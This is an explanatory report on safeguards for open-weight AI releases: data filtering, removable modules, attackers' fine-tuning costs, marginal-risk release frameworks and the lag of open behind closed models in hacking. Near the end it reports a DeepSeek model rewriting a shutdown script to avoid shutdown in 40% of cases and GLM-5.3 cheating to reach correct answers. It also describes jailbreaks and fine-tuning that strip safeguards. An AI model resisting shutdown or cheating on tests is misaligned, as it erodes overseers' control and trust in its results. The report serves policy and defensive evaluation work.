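Several studies in 2026 examined how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with hiding individual words and phrases. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. At the largest size, a model trained with medical words and phrases hidden did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. A model trained with whole documents removed did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

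Their study also gave evidence against the concern that a model must know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After refusal training, models trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. Models trained with whole documents removed did worse, and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

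Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. Every 50 steps of pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The resulting model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of a few hundred journal articles. General performance fell slightly, and performance on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, fell more.

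All of these models are much smaller than K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. There is less evidence from commercial models, and it is mixed. OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. But Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, so those versions may have stayed below the threshold more because the models had limited ability than because of the filter. Developers rarely disclose enough to settle such questions. Some filters also target other material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual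 harms for future training.

The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study, rates curating training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. But it doesn't suit every kind of harm. Casper and colleagues find it most promising for whole fields of science or engineering, and much less so for toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

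*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can assist censors, warns that filtering can also remove historical events or political viewpoints from what a model learns. Users of an open-weight model can't easily detect this without the training data.

### Keeping a capability in a removable part

Filtering depends on labelling the data correctly, which is difficult. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A higher threshold for flagging documents would discard fewer harmless ones but let more hazardous ones through.

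In modular training, the developer instead trains on all the data but directs what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a reserved set of parameters, then deletes those parameters before release. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology in a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The model processed text labelled as safe with those parameters switched off, so that the remaining parameters learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could change any parameter.

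The method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those parameters too, so the developer deletes that knowledge with the rest. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. They built a model with 800 million parameters and added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced a model that could work with any combination of the four modules. Getting five of those combinations by filtering required training five models, which took five times as much compute.

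A developer could publish the weights of such a model without the virology module and give vetted laboratories hosted access to the complete model. The developer would still have to protect the complete version from theft.

GRAM removed capabilities about as well as filtering when every document was labelled, and clearly better when only half were. After Roland and colleagues switched off the relevant modules, the model performed on the restricted subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. A lower figure means more of the capability was removed, but the model still had considerable ability in those subjects. Small models gain much of their skill at predicting specialist text from general language, and the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the researchers scaled up to 5 billion parameters.

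In his July statement on open weights, Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make them safer, though Anthropic helped produce it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested GRAM at frontier scale or checked whether later fine-tuning for chat weakens the separation between modules. Their simulated attacker had only about 0.5 million tokens of text, and they expect someone with much more could recover part of the missing capability.

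### What an attacker would have to spend

Two of these studies measured how much text on the missing subject a model needed to match one trained on the full dataset.

| Safeguard | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) alone | 13 million tokens | not tested |
| Document filtering | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
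| Document filtering plus RMU | not tested | 0.15 million |
| Word-level filtering | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million | not tested |
| Document filtering plus suppression | not tested | 2.09 million |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. Document filtering looks several hundred times stronger in one study than in the other, even though its model was smaller, because the studies used different text, training and attacks. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* come from a third test, based on answering questions. A developer's claim that a model resists a certain number of tokens therefore means very little without a description of the test.

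All of these amounts are small in dollar terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $50 in rented computing, which they consider enough to reverse the safeguard. K3 uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same run would cost about $750 by simple scaling. The real figure would probably be higher, because K3's full weights have to be spread over dozens of chips, and nobody has shown how many tokens a model of that size would need. Still, the cost of computing alone is unlikely to stop a determined group.

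Data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. An attacker would need real expertise to collect better material and recognise mistakes in it.

That obstacle disappears when the missing data is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues left all viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not in other proteins. Its performance fell mostly on retroviruses and barely changed on the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which cost $47 to $79, then restored the lost performance. The sequences came from a public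 database, so an attacker wouldn't have to create them.

An attacker can also avoid these costs by using another model, so a filtered release protects little if an equally capable unfiltered model is already available for download.

### Do these methods suit hacking?

Filtering suits biology fairly well because much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised papers. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work because a programmer who repairs a memory error and an attacker who exploits it both have to find it first, by reading the same code. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offence and defence as an open problem for filtering, and Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible by any method when capabilities overlap this much.

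The positive results for cybersecurity mostly concern what a model knows rather than its ability to carry out attacks. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such text. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports an unlearning method that greatly reduced a model's score on questions about offensive security while preserving its general knowledge of computing. Neither test required a model to break into a system.

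Whether hacking skill can be removed from a model depends partly on where it comes from, and accounts of Claude Mythos Preview disagree about this. Anthropic limited access to that model in spring 2026 so that selected organisations could first fix the vulnerabilities it found. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic hadn't trained it on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, filtering out security text would not have removed the skill, and a filter broad enough to remove it would have ruined the model for programmers.

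*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, offers a different explanation. It suggests that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds at a task. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is correct, a developer could skip that stage and release a model that is good at programming but mediocre at hacking. Moonshot appears to be relying on something similar with K3.1 Pro, though its removal of cyber data will have achieved less the more that general coding skills contribute to hacking.

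Even if cyber capability were successfully removed from a model, the removal would probably be less durable than in biology. A computer can automatically check whether an attack on a test system worked, so someone retraining the model would depend less on expert-written data, though reinforcement learning on a very large model would take a lot of computing power. Attackers also routinely give the model the target's code and error messages, and filtering can't prevent a model from using information supplied this way. These methods may hold back unskilled users for a while, but there is little reason to expect them to stop a skilled team.

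### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer that can't prevent tampering may still want to recognise its model later. A watermark is a pattern the developer plants in the weights or in the text and images the model produces. A fingerprint relies on traits that a model acquires in training and that partly persist in modified versions, so an investigator can compare two models and estimate whether one was derived from the other.

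Marks in the weights can help show which model another was derived from. A download site could use them to find copies of a model from which someone has removed the safeguards, and a developer could use them to check whether a company is selling the developer's model in breach of its licence. If a developer gave each vetted recipient a differently marked copy, the mark in a leaked file might also reveal who leaked it. This way of tracing leaks doesn't work after an open release, because everyone downloads the same file.

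Identifying marks in a model's weights provide almost no evidence of how the model was used. A victim of a cyberattack usually has some logs and malicious code but not the attacker's copy of the model, so there are no weights to inspect. Even with the weights, an investigator would learn which model it was but not who ran it or what they asked. Watermarks in the output could in theory provide some of this information, but the people investigators most need to trace have the strongest reason to remove them, and Tse and colleagues note that anyone who runs the weights can do so, for example by fine-tuning the model.

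The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though a careful offender can avoid leaving them. It expects the main barrier to adoption to be building the techniques into the platforms that distribute models.

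## How is a release judged before the weights go out?

Anyone with suitable text and a modest computing budget can undo most safeguards in a published model, so a developer has to judge before release whether the model would be acceptable without them. Most methods rely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if free videos already explain it, so testing what a model can do doesn't by itself show how much risk its release would add.

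### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps.

1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already limit it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

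When they applied these steps to published research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models add. Tse and colleagues note in their November 2026 framework for open-weight releases that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

Hacking is one of the easier subjects for such a comparison. Suppose 100 people of modest skill each try to break into a test copy of a clinic's outdated booking server. These figures are invented:

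| What they use | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|
| Search engines and free hacking tools | 10 |
| The best open model already available | 22 |
| The best closed model, with its host's filters and account checks | 25 |
| The new open weights, with refusals removed | 30 |

Per 100 attempts, the new weights add 20 successes over ordinary tools, 8 over the best existing open model and 5 over the closed model. The right baseline is whatever the people making the attempts would have used if the weights had stayed private. Here that is probably the closed model, so the marginal risk is 5 additional successes.

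A fair test compares the open weights, as attackers would alter them, with the closed model with its filters on, because attackers can't get the unfiltered version. Suppose the closed model would produce 40 successes with its filters off. A developer could easily compare the new weights with that figure and wrongly conclude that they add nothing.

A success rate also measures only part of the risk. More people may try when the model is free and no host can close their accounts, and the damage depends on what they reach. But the clinic's IT contractor could use the same weights to find the security hole first. Nobody can run the experiment for a pandemic weapon, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory methods, and have to guess how well the results apply to a real weapon.

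### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

A developer can reasonably test a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place, because that is how the public will use it. Published weights come without those safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes a gap between the model the developer evaluated and the derivatives other people make by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models or connecting it to tools. The original evaluation doesn't apply to these derivatives, and nobody has to evaluate them before using them.

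Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before publishing them. Ordinary tests, in which an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, show only some of what a malicious user could make a model do. An evaluator who can retrain the model and edit its weights gets closer to measuring the most it could do, but the result is still an estimate because someone may later find a better method.

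The evaluator also has to decide which users to imitate. Ordinary users mostly rely on jailbreaks that others have published, while skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agent frameworks around it, and a few well-resourced groups have data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Testing for only the first two groups isn't enough, even though they are by far the largest, because ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has already altered.

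OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the company hadn't released an open model since GPT-2 in 2019 and had delayed the new one over safety concerns. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described how they took the attacker's role, with the advantage of OpenAI's own training methods.

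They trained the model to comply with harmful requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text.

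The team then compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with existing open-weight models. It did worse than o3 in both areas, and o3 was below the "High" level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available in open models, but it didn't substantially advance them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

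Scoring below o3 is good evidence that gpt-oss was under OpenAI's own danger threshold, but it is weaker evidence about marginal risk, because people could use o3 only through a service with filters. The comparison with other open models addresses marginal risk more directly, but its result depended on what other developers had already published, so the same model might have looked riskier a year earlier.

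Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, which makes its test of gpt-oss fairly demanding. But OpenAI chose the tasks and the threshold, and it wanted to release the model. The test also used the agent frameworks available in mid-2025. A better framework can make the same weights more capable later, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

### Four dimensions and three zones

The Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI wanted a more general procedure, so they wrote a framework (Tse et al.) that combines four considerations.

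- Deployment environment is where and under what rules people will run the model. For open weights this could be almost anywhere.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible without safeguards, after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through DNA-order screening or fast software repairs.

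The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues argue that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one, because an open model has more possible users and fewer controls.

The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation, provided that the risk would still be acceptable if someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't recall the weights, so the response has to come from download sites, hosts and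 defenders.

Accounting for resilience is sensible, since a hacking tool does less damage where people install updates quickly. But the framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", and published weights become available to every society on the same day. A developer could base its assessment on a country with good hospitals and well-maintained software, even though people could use the same model to attack a country with neither. The framework also uses an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

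The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI opened to vetted security partners first and to everyone last. Tse and colleagues use the case to argue that a developer often has to choose a channel for a model, not just whether to release it. They don't report what Z.AI's safety evaluations found or which result would have stopped the release. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and testers a chance to find problems, but its final stage is as irreversible as an immediate download, so it protects people only if the developer is willing to stop partway.

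### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek tried to turn such judgements into company rules. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy on its website. The file was gone by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The article gives no reason for the removal. Reports on 4 and 5 December still described the policy as DeepSeek's, and none mentioned that the company had withdrawn the rules or restored the file. It is therefore unclear whether the policy is in force, and its contents are known mainly from press reports and copies that readers saved.

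The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) reported for the technology site Zhidx that evaluators ask in each domain what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They then compare the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

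- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can host them and publish the weights after its usual assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain below the closed frontier. DeepSeek has to analyse how close they come to its red lines, apply safeguards (preferably ones that survive publication), test the model without external filters, consider a staged release and get approval from an ethics committee.
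- L3 models match or exceed the closed frontier. DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports that the test without external filters applies to every model DeepSeek wants to publish. Hosted service and open weights need separate approvals, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model while keeping the weights private. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

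Assessing a model's tendencies makes more sense when the developer hosts the model than when it releases the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This difference matters when DeepSeek runs the model as a service. Once the weights are public, however, someone can fine-tune a well-behaved model to deceive, so for misuse its capability matters more than its tendencies.

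### An invented model, domain by domain

Heron is a model invented for illustration. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, but scoring each model out of 100 makes the grading easier to follow.

| Risk domain | Heron | Best open model | Best closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
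| Harmful manipulation | 71 | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 50 | L1 |

Heron averages about 51, compared with 54.5 for the best open models, so an overall ranking would make it look like a routine release. Grading each domain separately shows that Heron is better at manipulating people than any model now available, open or closed.

DeepSeek could still offer Heron through its own service if the filters there reduced the risk enough to pass the separate approval. To publish the weights, it would have to show a safety margin for manipulation. Suppose it can't, so it retrains Heron until the manipulation score falls to 64. That is higher than the best open model's score and lower than the best closed model's, so Heron is now L2 in two domains and L1 in the others. DeepSeek analyses the red lines again and tests the new version without filters, and the committee approves it.

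The retraining would deserve some suspicion, because if it only taught Heron to decline manipulative requests, an attacker could cheaply reverse it and get back a model that scores 71. Removing external filters for the test wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the refusals are in the weights. DeepSeek would have to try retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the reports on DeepSeek's policy mention only a test without guardrails.

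### When the baseline keeps rising

Once Heron is public, the best open score for cyberattacks rises from 58 to 62, and the next model will be compared with Heron. The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases like this can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

Suppose a model that scores 80 can cause serious harm, and a regulator allows any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best open model, which currently scores 58. Developers then publish models scoring 62, 66, 70, 74, 78 and 82. Each adds only 4 points, so the regulator approves them all, even though the sixth scores above 80 and together they have added 24 points.

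DeepSeek's levels would resist this better than the regulator's rule. An L1 model can't raise the best open score, because by definition it scores lower. Each of the six models would be L2 as long as closed models stayed ahead, so each would need a new analysis against a red line that stays fixed as competitors improve, and the sixth should fail that analysis.

But the boundaries between levels move. If another company published a model that scored 82 without doing a red-line analysis, DeepSeek's next model could score 81, count as L1, and avoid both the analysis and the committee. The upper boundary also rises as closed models improve. If DeepSeek had left Heron's manipulation score at 71 and waited until the best closed model reached 80, Heron would have dropped from L3 to L2 without becoming any safer.

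A low level reveals little about how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found this DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested, which would make the model L1 throughout. The model could still help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with troubleshooting laboratory work.

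The reply to the objection is that a rising baseline reflects a real change in the world. If attackers can already download a model that scores 82, withholding one that scores 81 protects almost nobody and deprives legitimate users of another option. In that case the mistake was publishing the first model above the line, and being strict with the second won't correct it. Defences may also have improved since then.

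This is convincing when the two models are otherwise alike, but they may not be. K3's size, for example, keeps most people from running it themselves. A model that scored slightly lower but ran on one office computer would be L1 and still put the capability within reach of many more people. Ranking models by capability alone leaves out this difference in access. A proper estimate of marginal risk would include it, since marginal risk measures what actual attackers could do.

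Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated rise in capability calls for a different release threshold. According to 程, DeepSeek's policy requires evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The published accounts don't include a cumulative threshold for stopping a release. A developer could also keep an old baseline alongside the current one. In the example, the sixth release is 4 points above the previous model but 24 above the starting point, and an assessor who sees both numbers is less likely to miss the trend.

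### Tying release to safety instead of to rivals

Two proposals for tiered release place less emphasis on what competitors have published. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argue that a model should become more open only as its developer provides evidence of safety. Most models could remain open for anyone to download. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but would be useful to science, its developer could give the weights to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use it without receiving the weights.

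MAIAM is stricter. It sorts AI systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work, and allows no public weights in the frontier tier. An assessor rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of its intended field, and a combination of purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T<sub>capability</sub>, T<sub>autonomy</sub>, T<sub>consequence</sub>, T<sub>use and safety</sub>)

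If the original Heron were rated 3 for capability because of its skill at manipulation, it would be in tier 3 even if it scored 1 on everything else. DeepSeek could then offer it only to vetted organisations, but DeepSeek's own policy would let it publish an L3 model after finding a sufficient safety margin. MAIAM also sets a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. This ceiling doesn't rise when a competitor releases something stronger.

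| Approach | What decides | Treatment of the riskiest models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Overall judgement on four dimensions | Suspended release | Mainly the developer |
| DeepSeek | Comparison with other models, then red lines | No open weights without a safety margin | Internal evaluators and committee |
| Özcan and colleagues | Evidence of safety | Vetted or sandboxed access, perhaps none | Developers, using standards from public institutes |
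| MAIAM | Highest of four ratings | No public weights | Preferably an independent body |

Two of MAIAM's rules work poorly for open-weight models. The autonomy rating depends partly on whether a system can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Someone who downloads the weights can add that ability with an agent framework, so the developer can't know the final rating at release. The safety rating depends on whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. Almost none do so far, so a strict assessor would give many open models the narrowest access in their tier or provisionally move them up a tier, including fairly weak models that the proposal is meant to keep open.

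Özcan and colleagues avoid some of this by leaving more to judgement. They set no numerical thresholds and instead ask public AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. That makes their proposal easier to adapt but harder to apply now. They acknowledge that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. *MAIAM* likewise accepts that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and that some developers elsewhere will publish anyway.

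### Who checks the company's assessment?

Under DeepSeek's policy, the company mostly evaluates its own releases. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Evaluation teams must be independent of the teams that manage releases, but the committee that approves L2 and L3 weights includes members of the model and product teams.

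The grading may matter even more than the committee, because L1 weights don't need the committee's approval. Whoever selects the tests and comparison models can therefore decide whether a release goes through the stricter procedure. DeepSeek's model cards must summarise the evaluations and explain the decision to publish. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Outsiders would learn that DeepSeek had found a margin, but they might not be able to check it.

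An outside evaluator can help judge a release. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment of V4 Pro 0813 from Concordia AI, which designed and ran the tests itself. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. The published results included some that a company would probably have preferred to omit. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

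In the most widely reported result, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% when guardrails were active. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. That could have changed its behaviour, so the 40% is a poor estimate of how often it would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

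The assessment also appears less thorough than Concordia AI's own framework recommends. Concordia AI based its conclusions on tests through an API, with and without guardrails, and its summary mentions no attempt to retrain the model as a determined attacker would. If the number in the model's name is its release date, 13 August, the assessment came out more than three months after the release, too late to inform it. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek's policy uses, which is a reason to want a second evaluator, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

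Government institutes can provide an outside evaluation. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated an earlier V4 Pro and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. UK and US government testers have also jointly examined Kimi K3. Once the weights are public, this kind of checking is easier because an institute can download and retrain the model without asking the developer, but attackers can download it too.

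Outsiders can check a model before release only if the developer cooperates or they have a legal power to demand access, as a government review programme might. According to Özcan and colleagues, outsiders with neither have no way to verify that a company has followed its own safety framework or that the framework works. Their example is Meta, which released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its framework, though it hadn't promised to publish one. *MAIAM* recommends that an independent body certify each model's tier, because self-grading by developers is quick but unverified, and legal thresholds are slow and coarse. The body would need skilled staff and access to the models. It would also have to work across borders, because otherwise a developer whose model failed in one country could publish it from another.

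## How long do capabilities stay behind closed access?

Keeping a model's weights private protects people only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, attackers can use the capability without a host's filters, account checks or monitoring. The delay between a closed model and its open equivalent is therefore the time defenders have to prepare, and the most time one developer can gain by withholding its weights.

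Defenders gain less time when a developer behind the frontier keeps its model private. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and it was the best open model for hacking until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If Z.AI had kept GLM-5.3 private, defenders would have gained about three months at most.

Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders more time. After Anthropic announced it in April, the selected organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. In the researchers' simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude's. The researchers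 work for Anthropic, though, and the hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied did get past the safeguards on hosted Claude models. Some attackers can therefore use a closed model's abilities before an open equivalent exists, unless the developer restricts access as tightly as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### From scores to months

Researchers usually measure the delay by matching an open model to the first closed model with the same score and counting the days between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method for general ability, with an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights.

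The count rises every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December the same pair of models gave a gap of 93 days. This level of ability stayed behind closed access for 64 days, which is the more useful number for judging how much time defenders had. Raschka uses the day the weights became public, which puts Kimi K3 95 days behind. Using its hosted launch, eleven days earlier, would put it 84 days behind. He also leaves out unreleased models, so closed developers' real lead is longer, but an unreleased model helps outside defenders only if its developer lets them use it.

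The number of months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, because that depends on how fast models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research organisation METR, which measures AI progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a person. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

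2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

If the length of tasks closed models can handle doubled every three months instead, the same 4.4-month delay would mean they could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as open models can. For hacking, The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimates task length doubles every 5.7 months and open models trail by about 5.7 months, so closed models can handle tasks about twice as long.

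### Why the estimates differ

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test, which gave different results.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography. They ranged from tasks that needed only a general technical background to ones that would challenge an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

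The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, contains about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even at release.

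AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the longer delay fits a wider pattern in which open models score well but generalise less well than closed ones (*Import AI 465*).

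*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that open developers train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, more than closed developers do. Scores can also mislead when a model cheats. GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating when the security company Irregular tested it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

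The research group Epoch AI combines results from several hacking tests into one index. On this index, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matches the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore be able to build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview can, without being as good at hacking overall.

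| What the test measured | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear that the delay is shrinking in general. AISI's figures for the delay in hacking ability fell, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average delay in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and forecast that an open model would catch up on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. Dborin's own average delay over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under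 five months.

Distillation may help open developers catch up, but closed laboratories could pull ahead again. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they could do so by training models directly on their users' feedback. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open models will match a sudden jump like the one Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in spring 2026.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

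Kimi K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but was much further behind in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

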